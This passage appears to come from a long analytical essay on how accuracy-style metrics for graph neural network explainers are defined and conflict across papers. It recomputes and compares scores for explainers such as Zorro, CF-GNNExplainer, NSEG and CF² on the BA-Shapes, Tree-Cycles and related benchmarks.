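| *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* | F1 or ROC AUC | 0.67 or 0.979 |
| *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* | Share of true features found, or share of predictions that survive | 0.67, or not determined by the ground truth |
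| *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* | Classification accuracy of the top k edges | 0.96 |

*A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* adds to the confusion by describing ROC AUC as a comparison of the "top-k raw scores" with the true labels. Taken literally, this would leave every edge below rank k out of the calculation. Explainer A's top six edges include four true edges and two others. The true edge ranks higher in six of the eight pairs these form, so the ROC AUC would be 0.75 instead of 0.979. The phrase is probably loose wording, since ROC AUC normally covers all the candidates.

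The formula can change within a paper. *BetaExplainer* calculates "accuracy" as ordinary classification accuracy for datasets from SERGIO, a simulator of gene activity, but calculates it differently for artificial graphs from the ShapeGGen generator. The ShapeGGen evaluation also uses only the best-performing subgraph, while the SERGIO evaluation uses the whole graph.

### Where the phrase came from

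Himmelhuber and colleagues attribute the matching-rate definition to "Hard Masking for Explaining Graph Neural Networks", a 2020 manuscript by Thorben Funke, Megha Khosla and Avishek Anand, who developed the explainer Zorro. The attribution is doubtful because the definition's wording is almost identical to a sentence about matching important edges in Yuan and colleagues' survey, whereas Zorro selects nodes and node features. The survey comes directly after the manuscript in Himmelhuber and colleagues' reference list, so they may have cited the wrong entry.

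In the later paper, *Zorro*, Funke and colleagues define accuracy as the fraction of nodes that the explanation classifies correctly. This is classification accuracy computed over nodes instead of edges.

### Zorro's results on BA-Community

Zorro adds nodes and features to an explanation one at a time. It stops when the GNN's prediction stays the same often enough while random values replace everything outside the explanation. Funke and colleagues tested Zorro with required rates of 0.85 and 0.98.

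To compare explanations with a known answer, Funke and colleagues trained a three-layer GNN on BA-Community and explained its predictions for nodes in houses. The correct explanation was always the five nodes of the house. For explainers with soft masks, they took the five most important nodes. GNNExplainer scores edges, so they went down its ranking and added both ends of each edge until they had at least five nodes.

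| Explainer | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GradInput | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Grad | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| SubgraphX | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Zorro (0.85) | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Zorro (0.98) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Empty explanation | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| PGExplainer | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Grad ranks nodes by the gradient of the GNN's output with respect to their features, and GradInput multiplies that gradient by the feature values. PGM-Explainer returns a set of nodes directly.

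The empty explanation has a higher accuracy than GNNExplainer because fewer than half of the nodes that GNNExplainer returns are correct (its precision is 0.40). Each correct node added to an empty explanation raises the number of correct labels by one, and each wrong node lowers it by one. An explanation is therefore more accurate than the empty one only if more than half of its nodes are correct, regardless of how many candidates there are.

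The empty explanation also reveals roughly how many candidates there were. Its only mistakes are the five house nodes, so

1 − 5/N = 0.84

which gives N ≈ 31. This doesn't match the paper's own illustration of the problem, which has five house nodes and 100 others. An empty explanation would then score 0.95.

### Why precision and accuracy disagree

Zorro has the highest precision in the table (0.95), but four other explainers have a higher accuracy than its 0.85 because Zorro returns fewer nodes. Its accuracy is 0.06 above that of the empty explanation, so with 31 candidates it must return about 1.9 more correct nodes than wrong ones. At a precision of 0.95, that is about two nodes in total.

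The paper's sparsity scores support this estimate. For a hard mask, the score is the natural logarithm of the number of selected nodes. GradInput's 1.61 corresponds to five nodes, as expected, and Zorro's 0.65 corresponds to 1.9. (The check does not work for every explainer. PGM-Explainer's 2.30 would mean ten nodes, and a ten-node explanation cannot have a precision of 0.75 when only five nodes are correct.)

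The approximate counts per explanation are as follows:

| | GradInput | Zorro (0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes returned | 5 | 2.1 |
| Correct nodes returned | 4.45 | 2.0 |
| Wrong nodes returned | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Correct nodes missed | 0.55 | 3.0 |
| Recall | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.56 |

Zorro hardly ever includes a wrong node, but it misses three of the five correct ones. Those misses lower its accuracy but not its precision. Even a two-node explanation with both nodes correct would have an accuracy of only 1 − 3/31 = 0.90, so Zorro's accuracy is about as high as it can be for an explanation of that size.

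Funke and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the soft-mask explainers. They set these explainers to return five nodes, the size of the correct answer, to make them stronger competitors, but did not fix the number of nodes for Zorro. The table therefore doesn't show which explainer is better when both return the same number of nodes. If GradInput's mistakes are mostly in fourth and fifth place, its first two nodes could be more precise than Zorro's.

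The correct answer also includes the node whose prediction needs explaining. An explainer can therefore get one node right by always returning this one, which matters more for a two-node explanation than for a five-node one.

High precision on this dataset is not strong evidence that an explainer has identified what the GNN relies on. Funke and colleagues repeated the test on a GNN with random weights. Grad's precision was 0.94, higher than its 0.87 on the fully trained GNN, and GradInput's was 0.88. An untrained network can't have learned to recognise houses, so these explainers probably scored well because the house nodes are close to the explained node. Zorro's precision on the untrained network was 0.00.

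### PGExplainer's accuracy of 0.21

PGExplainer's entry in the table is too low to be the classification accuracy of a five-node explanation. The worst such explanation would include five wrong nodes and miss all five correct ones, making ten mistakes among 31 candidates, for an accuracy of 0.68. At PGExplainer's precision of 0.19, the accuracy should be about 0.74.

The evaluation may have treated nearly all the candidate nodes as part of the explanation. An explanation with all five correct nodes and 25 wrong ones would have an accuracy of about 0.2 and a precision of 0.17, close to the printed figures. But in the appendix's examples, PGExplainer returns only small sets of nodes. It returns five for one prediction and fewer than five, the same set as Zorro, for another.

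The figure might instead be recall. PGExplainer's sparsity score of 1.73 corresponds to 5.6 nodes. If 19% of them are correct, the explanation contains 5.6 × 0.19 = 1.1 of the five correct nodes, a recall of 0.21. The column would then use both readings of "matching rate". The paper doesn't explain the low value, so it could also be an ordinary error.

### Setting K to the size of the answer

As with explainer A, precision, recall and F1 are equal whenever an explanation has as many edges as there are true ones. If K is that number, all three equal TP/K, the top-K match rate. Call this rate p. The explanation then includes K(1 − p) wrong edges and misses the same number of true ones. If there are N candidates,

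classification accuracy = 1 − 2K(1 − p)/N

The same formula applies to nodes. With K = 5, N = 31 and p = 0.40, it gives 0.81, which matches GNNExplainer's accuracy in the Zorro table. For GradInput it gives 0.96.

The two readings of "matching rate" therefore rank explainers identically when K equals the true size and all explainers are scored on the same candidates, but their values can still differ widely. The next table assumes six true edges and uses the 100 candidates of the earlier example and the average numbers of candidates that Lucic and colleagues counted for Tree-Cycles (19) and BA-Shapes (1,106).

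| Top-6 match rate | Accuracy, 19 candidates | Accuracy, 100 candidates | Accuracy, 1,106 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.989 |
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.995 |
| 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With 1,106 candidate edges, the top-K match rate is much easier to interpret than the accuracy. It also depends on the number of candidates, N, but in a different way, because six edges chosen at random have an expected match rate of 6/N. That is 0.32 on Tree-Cycles, with 19 candidates, and 0.005 on BA-Shapes, with 1,106, so a match rate of 0.50 is much more impressive on BA-Shapes.

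Setting K to the size of the true explanation reveals part of the answer, a flaw that Himmelhuber and colleagues criticised in the GNNExplainer tests. One explainer might give high scores to three edges and another to sixty, but if K is six, evaluators take the top six edges from each and the two explanations look equally concise.

The rule also avoids the limits that other explanation sizes place on precision or recall. With six true edges, recall cannot exceed 0.50 for a three-edge explanation, nor can precision for a twelve-edge one. Only a six-edge explanation can score 1 on both. A top-K match rate is therefore probably higher than the F1 score users would get if they had to guess the size.

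The leak does less harm when an evaluator compares the rankings of several soft-mask explainers, since all of them get the same help. It is a bigger problem when some explainers choose the size of their own explanations. Explainer B, for instance, returned two edges, both true, and scored the other 98 edges 0. To fill six places, an evaluator would have to pick four more edges from this tie. A random pick would add 0.16 true edges on average, for a match rate of 0.36. The score would barely reflect B's decision to return only two edges.

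### Top-K match rate and ROC AUC on the same explanations

*On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reports both measures for the same explainers. Its own explainer, NSEG, looks for parts of the graph that are enough to produce the prediction and whose removal changes it. One version selects only edges, and the other also selects node features. The comparison includes CF-GNNExplainer, which looks for a small set of edges whose removal changes the prediction, and CF², which also aims for the part it selects to preserve the prediction on its own.

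Cai and colleagues call the top-K match rate "Top-K Accuracy". They set K to the number of true edges, which is 6 for BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles and 12 for Tree-Grid.

| Explainer | BA-Shapes, top-K | BA-Shapes, ROC AUC | Tree-Cycles, top-K | Tree-Cycles, ROC AUC | Tree-Grid, top-K | Tree-Grid, ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.718 | 0.851 | 0.625 | 0.509 | 0.711 | 0.573 |
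| PGExplainer | 0.837 | 0.952 | 0.833 | 0.820 | 0.612 | 0.539 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.650 | – | 0.824 | – | 0.729 | – |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 0.743 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.635 | 0.748 | 0.667 |
| CF² | 0.803 | 0.898 | 0.716 | 0.602 | 0.697 | 0.612 |
| NSEG, edges | 0.886 | 0.966 | 0.802 | 0.657 | 0.754 | 0.665 |
| NSEG, edges and features | 0.900 | 0.981 | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.754 | 0.669 |

NSEG with features ranks first on both measures for BA-Shapes and Tree-Grid, and PGExplainer ranks first on both for Tree-Cycles. The six explainers with both scores form 15 pairs per dataset, or 45 across the three datasets, and six of those pairs are in a different order under the two measures.

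On BA-Shapes, top-K and ROC AUC rank the explainers in the same order except for GNNExplainer and CF-GNNExplainer. CF-GNNExplainer finds slightly more of the true edges in its top six, but GNNExplainer has the better ROC AUC. On Tree-Grid, GNNExplainer beats CF² on top-K but has a lower ROC AUC. CF-GNNExplainer and the edges-only NSEG also swap places, though their scores differ by less than 0.01 on both measures.

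The largest change is on Tree-Cycles, where NSEG with features ranks fifth of the six by top-K match rate but second by ROC AUC. Adding features to NSEG lowers its match rate there from 0.802 to 0.693 but raises its ROC AUC slightly, from 0.657 to 0.668.

Such reversals arise because the top-K match rate depends only on which edges make the first K places. It ignores their order within those places and the position of any true edge that misses the cut. ROC AUC takes account of every position. Consider two rankings of 19 edges, six of them true:

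| Ranks of the true edges | Top-6 match rate | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 18, 19 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The first ranking puts more true edges in the top six but places the other two last. The second puts three true edges just below the top six. The first is more useful to someone who will see only six edges, and the second to someone who might look at ten.

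Cai and colleagues suggest that NSEG does less well on Tree-Cycles because it isn't designed to rank edges, and both measures are sensitive to ranking. This may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why the version of NSEG that does better on one measure does worse on the other.

GNNExplainer's scores on Tree-Cycles are also hard to reconcile. Its ROC AUC of 0.509 is about what a random ranking would get, but its match rate of 0.625, an average of 3.75 true edges in the top six, is nearly twice the 0.32 expected by chance with 19 candidates. Even the least favourable ranking with that many true edges in the top six would give an average ROC AUC of about 0.52, which is above 0.509.

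This difference could come from pooling the edges of all nodes before computing ROC AUC, which may put GNNExplainer at a disadvantage. Pooling would not affect the match rate if Cai and colleagues took the top six edges for each node separately. PGExplainer is probably less sensitive to pooling, and its similar values on the two measures (0.833 and 0.820) fit this explanation. Variation in the size of the computation graphs could also contribute.

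The scores for PGExplainer and PGM-Explainer need extra caution. PGExplainer's results vary a great deal between runs. Its match rate on Tree-Cycles has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.088, so its lead over the edges-only NSEG there is uncertain. PGM-Explainer returns nodes, so Cai and colleagues scored it on nodes, with K set to 5, 6 and 9 for the three datasets. Its top-K scores are not directly comparable with the others because finding five house nodes is a different task from finding six house edges, with a different random baseline.

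### All of the target nodes, or a share of them

*QGShap* (2025), a paper on using quantum computing to speed up GNN explanations, defines top-k accuracy as how often the "ground-truth target nodes" appear among the k most important nodes. If this means the average share of target nodes found, it is the same kind of measure as Cai and colleagues' top-K accuracy. On a stricter reading, an explanation succeeds only if all its target nodes are in the top k.

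The two readings can give the same explainer very different scores. Suppose ten graphs have two target nodes each, and the explainer always ranks one of them first and the other last. With k = 2, it finds half of the target nodes, so its average match rate is 0.50. Under the stricter rule, which requires both target nodes, it fails on all ten graphs and scores 0. If one target node were enough for a success, it would score 1. The three versions are guaranteed to agree only when each graph has a single target node.

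The stricter rule also makes larger answers harder to get right. Explainer A ranked the six true edges 1, 2, 4, 5, 9 and 12. It would fail for every k below 12, even though four of the six are in its top five. An evaluator could choose k = 12 to let it pass, but half of the returned edges would then be wrong, and the score would not reflect that.

*QGShap* also includes "Graph Explanation Accuracy", which is the Jaccard index between the returned nodes and the true ones. Unlike top-k accuracy, it goes down when an explanation includes extra nodes. With k = 12, explainer A would score 1 on the strict top-k test, but its Jaccard index would be 6/12 = 0.50.

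## CF-GNNExplainer: the proportion of explanations that are correct

The strict version of top-k accuracy counts an explanation as wrong if it misses part of the answer. Lucic and colleagues also judge each explanation as a whole, but they count it as wrong if it includes anything outside the answer. Their rule suits the explainer they were testing, CF-GNNExplainer, which is designed to return as few edges as possible.

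### Explaining a prediction by changing it

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that changes the model's prediction. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (Lučić, 2022), the thesis that includes the work on CF-GNNExplainer, uses this definition for all kinds of data. CF-GNNExplainer can only remove edges, so its explanation is a set of edges whose removal makes the GNN predict a different class. For example, suppose a graph contains a tree and a ring, and a GNN predicts that a node is in the ring. Removing one edge of the ring turns it into a chain. If the GNN then predicts that the node is in the tree, that edge is the explanation.

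CF-GNNExplainer gives each edge of the computation graph a weight and removes the edges whose weight falls below 0.5. It adjusts the weights to change the prediction while removing few edges, and returns the smallest set of removed edges it found that does so. A smaller set may exist. Verma, Medya and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity*, proved that finding the smallest set of edge changes is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always succeeds. CF-GNNExplainer may also find no counterfactual.

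Lucic and colleagues define accuracy as the mean proportion of explanations that are "correct" in this sense:

accuracy = explanations that remove only motif edges / explanations judged

This rule doesn't require an explanation to contain the whole motif. That makes sense for a counterfactual, which should remove no more edges than are needed to change the prediction. If removing one edge of a six-edge ring is enough, a measure that rewarded recall would still favour removing all six.

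Lucic and colleagues also use accuracy to check that CF-GNNExplainer's removals are informative and not adversarial. An adversarial attack makes a small change to the input to fool a model, so it too flips predictions with few edits. The paper's other measures, how often the prediction changes and how many edges that takes, don't distinguish informative removals from adversarial ones.

Accuracy does not measure how much of the motif an explanation has found. An explanation with one edge has perfect accuracy if that edge is in the motif, but its recall is only 0.17 and its F1 score 0.29 if the motif is a six-edge ring. For a 12-edge grid, recall is 0.08 and F1 is 0.15. A user who wants to see the pattern that the GNN recognises would learn little from such an explanation.

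### CF-GNNExplainer against simple baselines

Lucic and colleagues compare CF-GNNExplainer with three simple ways of removing edges. Random removes edges at random. 1HOP keeps only the edges in the explained node's immediate neighbourhood. RM-1HOP removes only those edges, which cuts the node off from its neighbours.

| Method | Tree-Cycles, accuracy | Edges removed | Tree-Grid, accuracy | Edges removed | BA-Shapes, accuracy | Edges removed |
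|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.63 | 4.70 | 0.77 | 9.06 | 0.17 | 503.31 |
| 1HOP | 0.45 | 15.64 | 0.72 | 29.30 | 0.18 | 504.18 |
| RM-1HOP | – | 2.11 | – | 2.27 | 0.99 | 10.56 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 0.94 | 2.09 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 0.96 | 2.39 |

CF-GNNExplainer has the highest accuracy on the two tree datasets, and RM-1HOP is slightly ahead on BA-Shapes. RM-1HOP does well there without any search, because most edges that touch a house node are house edges.

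Random scores 0.77 on Tree-Grid because many edges near a grid node belong to the grid, so a random choice is often right. An accuracy of 0.96 is therefore a much bigger achievement on BA-Shapes, where Random scores 0.17, than on Tree-Grid.

The small number of removed edges also limits how much of each motif the explanations can contain. Even if every removed edge were a motif edge, average recall would be about 0.35 on Tree-Cycles, 0.12 on Tree-Grid and 0.40 on BA-Shapes. (These limits are approximate, since the averages include explanations for nodes outside the motifs.)

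### GNNExplainer's 0.24 and its 0.925

Lucic and colleagues also scored GNNExplainer this way. They removed the edges it rated most important, varying the number from one up to the size of the motif. On BA-Shapes its accuracy fell from 0.52 with one edge to 0.24 with six. On Tree-Grid it only fell from 0.79 with one edge to 0.74 with all twelve.

The GNNExplainer paper reports 0.925 for BA-Shapes, also as explanation accuracy. This is compatible with the 0.24 in the CF-GNNExplainer paper because 0.925 is a ROC AUC, while 0.24 is the proportion of explanations that are correct. As calculated earlier, a ROC AUC of 0.925 leaves room for about 82 other edges to rank above the average true edge, so the same ranking could easily have only one or two house edges in its top six.

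Besides using a different metric, Lucic and colleagues trained their own GNN, so GNNExplainer was explaining a different model. They also had to choose a cut-off, which ROC AUC does not need. GNNExplainer searches for edges that are enough to preserve the prediction, but their test removes those edges to see if the prediction changes. Edges that are sufficient for a prediction may not be necessary for it, so removing them may not change it. Lucic and colleagues point out that GNNExplainer was not built for this task.

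Other results suggest that these differences matter a great deal. If 0.24 is the average share of the six removed edges that belong to a house, it is the same statistic as the top-six match rate. Cai and colleagues report a match rate of 0.718 for GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes. Himmelhuber and colleagues' recalls for six-edge explanations average about 0.56 when weighted by the number of nodes in each position. The same explainer would then have three values between 0.24 and 0.72 on the same benchmark and measure. On Tree-Grid, by contrast, Cai and colleagues' 0.711 is close to the 0.74 here.

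### All or nothing, or an average share

Whether 0.24 is an average share depends on how Lucic and colleagues calculated accuracy. Their wording treats each explanation as either right or wrong, but "mean proportion" could also describe the average share of removed edges that lie inside the motifs. Or they may have pooled the removed edges from all explanations and calculated the share that are motif edges.

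Suppose the outputs of explainers A and B from the earlier example were two explanations from one method, and an evaluator had to score them together. A returned six edges, four of them true, and B returned two, both true.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 1 of 2 explanations has no wrong edges | 0.50 |
| Average share | (4/6 + 2/2) / 2 | 0.83 |
| Pooled share | (4 + 2) / (6 + 2) | 0.75 |

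The paper's supplement supports the all-or-nothing reading. Lucic and colleagues give no standard deviation for accuracy there, saying it is "a proportion as opposed to a mean". That would be reasonable if each explanation scored either 0 or 1, but an average of shares is a mean and has a standard deviation.

The printed scores suggest that accuracy was not computed with the all-or-nothing rule. On BA-Shapes, Random removes an average of 503 edges, but the entire graph has only 80 × 6 = 480 house edges, so a removal of that size can't consist only of house edges. Under the all-or-nothing rule, Random's accuracy of 0.17 would mean that about one in six removals contained only house edges.

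This evidence is weaker than it looks, because 503 is an average over all nodes and some house nodes have very small computation graphs. In every house, at least one node is two steps away from the node that links the house to the base graph. In a three-layer GNN, such a node's computation graph contains the six house edges, the linking edge and little else. Random removes about 42% of the edges in a computation graph, so it would leave the linking edge in place more than half the time. If one house node in five has a computation graph this small, these nodes alone could produce an all-or-nothing score of about 0.12.

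The 1HOP baseline gives a clearer test, since we can work out what it removes. In Tree-Cycles, one edge connects each ring to the tree. For every ring node except the one directly opposite this connection, the computation graph contains that edge or tree edges beyond it, and 1HOP removes at least one of them. The opposite node is too far away for its computation graph in a three-layer GNN to extend past the ring. So only about one ring node in six can pass the all-or-nothing rule, which would give a score of about 0.17, but the reported score is 0.45.

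On Tree-Grid, at most three of the nine nodes in a grid can pass, so the score cannot exceed about 0.33, but the reported score is 0.72.

Leaving out failed cases probably can't explain the gap. After 1HOP has removed the other edges, the GNN's prediction depends only on the explained node and its neighbours. If all nodes have the same features, any two nodes with the same number of neighbours must get the same prediction, so they succeed or fail together. Even if the all-or-nothing score included only the most favourable group of such nodes, it would be about 0.20 on Tree-Cycles and no higher than 0.50 on Tree-Grid. Random noise edges and misclassified nodes make these limits approximate, but the reported scores are well above them.

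GNNExplainer's scores on Tree-Grid fit the same pattern. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a twelve-edge explanation is correct only if it contains exactly the twelve edges of the grid. A score of 0.74 would then mean that GNNExplainer recovered the whole grid for about three nodes in four, and that once its first edge was right, it almost never made a mistake in the next eleven. The scores, which stay between 0.74 and 0.79, are far more plausible as the average share of edges that are correct.

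The scores in the paper are therefore probably average shares. The front page of Lucic and colleagues' code repository lists the same three accuracies for CF-GNNExplainer but gives no formula. The script that prints the accuracies, evaluate.py, would show how they are calculated.

The choice between average share and all-or-nothing accuracy makes only a modest difference for CF-GNNExplainer. If the 0.94 on Tree-Cycles is an average share of correct edges, and a typical faulty explanation has one wrong edge out of two, then about 12% of explanations are faulty and the all-or-nothing accuracy is 0.88. Accuracy would fall further for methods that remove more edges, because each extra edge could make the explanation incorrect. The stated all-or-nothing rule would therefore probably have given CF-GNNExplainer a larger lead over Random and 1HOP than the paper reports.

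### Nodes without a counterfactual

Accuracy covers only nodes predicted to be in a motif, and Lucic and colleagues also appear to leave out any node for which the method found no counterfactual. They report no accuracy for RM-1HOP on the two tree datasets, where it could not change the prediction for any motif node. If they had counted these failures as wrong, RM-1HOP's accuracy there would be 0.

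The paper reports the failures separately as "fidelity", the share of nodes whose prediction stays the same after the removal. Lower is better. CF-GNNExplainer's fidelity is 0.21 on Tree-Cycles, 0.07 on Tree-Grid and 0.39 on BA-Shapes. So on BA-Shapes, where its accuracy is 0.96, it found no explanation for 39% of the nodes.

The fidelity figures cover all test nodes, not just those in motifs, so the exact number of motif nodes that dropped out can't be calculated from them. The table shows what accuracy would be if failures counted as 0, under two assumptions. The first is that motif nodes fail as often as other nodes. The second, the worst case, is that every failure is a motif node. The worst-case calculation uses the number of motif nodes in each full dataset, as listed by Verma and colleagues: 360 of 871 in Tree-Cycles, 720 of 1,231 in Tree-Grid and 400 of 700 in BA-Shapes.

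| Method and dataset | Fidelity | Reported accuracy | Failures spread evenly | All failures in motifs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer, Tree-Cycles | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| CF-GNNExplainer, Tree-Grid | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| CF-GNNExplainer, BA-Shapes | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| RM-1HOP, BA-Shapes | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

On BA-Shapes, RM-1HOP's lead over CF-GNNExplainer grows from 0.03 to 0.19 if the failures are spread evenly. If CF-GNNExplainer's failures were mostly on nodes outside the houses, CF-GNNExplainer could score higher than RM-1HOP.

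Failures can be concentrated in one class of nodes. RM-1HOP leaves the explained node with no neighbours. If all nodes have the same features, the GNN must give every isolated node the same prediction, so RM-1HOP fails for all the nodes that already had that prediction, and only those. On the tree datasets, the GNN probably predicts "motif" for an isolated node, which would explain why RM-1HOP changed no motif node's prediction. Its fidelity there, 0.46 on Tree-Cycles and 0.61 on Tree-Grid, is close to the share of nodes that belong to motifs, 0.41 and 0.58.

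The same effect may have raised RM-1HOP's accuracy on BA-Shapes. One of the five nodes in each house has an edge to the base graph, and RM-1HOP removes that edge when it isolates the node. If all house nodes were counted, the accuracy could be at most 0.80 under the all-or-nothing rule and 0.95 as an average share. The reported 0.99 is possible only if many of these connecting nodes were not counted, or if removing the edge to the base graph was not treated as a mistake.

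Leaving out failures is reasonable when measuring how far to trust the explanations a method returns. It can mislead when comparing methods, because a method that returns explanations only for easy cases will look more accurate than one that returns them for all cases.

### Later versions of the rule

Verma and colleagues describe the measure as the percentage of edges in the counterfactual that belong to the motif, and say that this is standard in earlier papers, including the CF-GNNExplainer paper. They therefore read it as a share of edges, not of fully correct explanations. It is unclear from their wording whether they average over explanations or pool the edges.

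Their own explainer, InduCE, can add edges as well as remove them, which makes the rule harder to apply. In one of their examples, a node lies just outside a motif, and adding one edge would complete the pattern and change the node's class, which no removal could do. The added edge is not part of any planted motif, and a rule that covers only nodes already predicted to be in a motif would exclude this node.

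Two papers address part of this problem with a looser measure called motif proximity, which is the share of edits that touch the motif. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026) reports it for a new explainer that adds and removes edges, and *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) uses it for six existing ones. Added edges can count under this measure, and it is more generous to removals. For example, the edge between a house and the base graph is outside the house but touches it, so removing only that edge would score 0 under the older rule and presumably 1 under motif proximity.

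Motif proximity still covers only the cases in which the explainer found a counterfactual. The comparative study reports the share of such cases separately, as "validity". The study leaves out a random baseline for node classification because random edits near a motif node are likely to change its prediction anyway. The CF-GNNExplainer paper supports this, since its random baseline gets a perfect fidelity of 0. But without a random baseline, it is hard to know how much of a high motif proximity comes from the small size of the neighbourhood.

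Other recent papers leave the motif out of the evaluation. *COMBINEX* (2025), whose explainer changes node features as well as edges, bases its claims on validity, fidelity and sparsity. *Quantitative Assessment of GNN Counterfactual Explanation Robustness and Reproducibility under Adversarial Influence* (Mohammadi, Müller and colleagues, December 2025) reproduces CF-GNNExplainer's results after retuning its settings. It scores the explainer on "necessity", the share of cases in which removing the explanation changes the prediction. The scores are 0.61 on BA-Shapes and 0.79 on Tree-Cycles, which are 1 minus the original fidelities. The study's list of the metrics in the CF-GNNExplainer paper does not mention accuracy.

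In the same study, Nettack, an adversarial attack, had higher necessity than the counterfactual explainers on BA-Shapes when only a few edits were allowed. Without the motif check, necessity alone would make the attack look like the best explainer. Lucic and colleagues introduced accuracy to prevent this confusion.

Two of these papers also use "accuracy" for something else. Mohammadi and colleagues write that Random beat all other methods in the original paper "with 0.0 percent accuracy", but the 0 is its fidelity. Random's accuracy in that paper ranges from 0.17 to 0.77. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026), which presents the explainer XPlore, puts placeholders in its figures for "explainers with 0% accuracy". This apparently means explainers that never changed a prediction and so had no counterfactual to plot. By that definition, Random would have had 100% accuracy in the CF-GNNExplainer paper,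 and CF-GNNExplainer would have had 61% on BA-Shapes instead of 96%.

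## CF²: the same explanations under four scores

When two papers disagree about an explainer, it is hard to tell how much is due to the measure, because they usually also trained different GNNs and used different copies of the data. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022) mostly avoids this problem by running four explainers on one trained GNN per dataset and scoring the explanations by accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Its "accuracy" appears to be classification accuracy.

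### The experiment

The paper introduces CF², which looks for a small set of edges that preserves the prediction on its own and changes it when removed. GNNExplainer looks only for edges that preserve the prediction, and CF-GNNExplainer looks only for edges whose removal changes it. The fourth explainer, Gem, measures how removing edges affects predictions, then trains a neural network on those measurements to produce explanations.

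Tan and colleagues trained a three-layer GNN on each of BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and Mutag0. Mutag0 is a selection of molecules from MUTAG in which the ground-truth explanation is a benzene ring with a nitro group (NO₂). Each GNN classified about 98% of cases correctly.

GNNExplainer and Gem need the explanation size to be set by hand. Tan and colleagues set it to the true size, six edges, on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, and to 15 edges on Mutag0. CF-GNNExplainer and CF² set the size automatically, without this help. All scores below are percentages.

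| Dataset and explainer | Edges returned | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BA-Shapes** | | | | | |
| GNNExplainer | 6.00 | 95.25 | 60.08 | 60.08 | 60.08 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 5.79 | 94.39 | 67.19 | 54.11 | 56.79 |
| Gem | 6.00 | 96.97 | 64.16 | 64.16 | 64.16 |
| CF² | 6.21 | 96.37 | 73.15 | 68.18 | 66.61 |
| **Tree-Cycles** | | | | | |
| GNNExplainer | 6.00 | 92.78 | 68.06 | 68.06 | 68.06 |
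| CF-GNNExplainer | 3.44 | 90.27 | 87.40 | 47.45 | 59.10 |
| Gem | 6.00 | 89.88 | 57.23 | 57.23 | 57.23 |
| CF² | 5.81 | 93.26 | 84.92 | 73.84 | 75.69 |
| **Mutag0** | | | | | |
| GNNExplainer | 15.00 | 96.96 | 59.71 | 85.17 | 68.85 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 7.72 | 96.91 | 66.09 | 39.46 | 47.39 |
| Gem | 15.00 | 96.43 | 63.12 | 47.11 | 54.68 |
| CF² | 14.95 | 97.34 | 65.28 | 88.59 | 72.56 |

### Where the order changes

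On BA-Shapes, Gem has the highest accuracy (96.97 against 96.37 for CF²), but CF² has the highest F1 (66.61 against 64.16). On Mutag0, CF-GNNExplainer has higher accuracy than Gem but lower F1.

Explainers with nearly equal accuracy can also differ widely in how many true edges they find. On Mutag0, GNNExplainer and CF-GNNExplainer are 0.05 points apart on accuracy and 21 points apart on F1. GNNExplainer returns 15 edges, about nine true and six wrong, and its recall implies that it misses only one or two true edges. CF-GNNExplainer returns about half as many edges and misses about six of the ten or so true ones. A chemist would see most of the toxic group in GNNExplainer's explanation but less than half of it in CF-GNNExplainer's.

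On Tree-Cycles, CF-GNNExplainer has the highest precision (87.40) and the lowest recall (47.45). It returns 3.44 edges on average, so even if every edge had been right, its recall could not have exceeded 3.44 / 6 = 57%.

Four explainers form six pairs on each of the three datasets, or 18 in all. Accuracy and F1 rank two of these pairs differently. Precision and recall rank nine differently, as many as two unrelated rankings would on average.

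### What an empty explanation would score

The four accuracies on BA-Shapes lie between 94% and 97%. An explanation with no edges would probably score about the same.

We can estimate its score from the two explainers that always return six edges, for which each missed true edge means two mistakes. GNNExplainer misses 39.92% of the six true edges, or 2.4, and so makes 4.8 mistakes per explanation. These are 4.75% of the candidates, which implies about 4.8 / 0.0475 = 101 candidates. The same calculation for Gem gives 142. An empty explanation makes six mistakes, so its accuracy would be

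1 − 6/101 = 94.1% or 1 − 6/142 = 95.8%

CF-GNNExplainer's 94.39% is hardly better than the lower estimate, and GNNExplainer's 95.25% falls between the two.

This is an inference from averages, not a result that Tan and colleagues report. It assumes that every correct answer has six edges, and that an explainer's mistakes are not concentrated in unusually large or small computation graphs. The second assumption is doubtful for BA-Shapes, where graph sizes vary widely. One mistake among ten candidate edges lowers accuracy a hundred times as much as one among a thousand, so mistakes in small graphs affect the average most. This may be why the estimate is so far below the mean of 1,106 edges that Lucic and colleagues counted.

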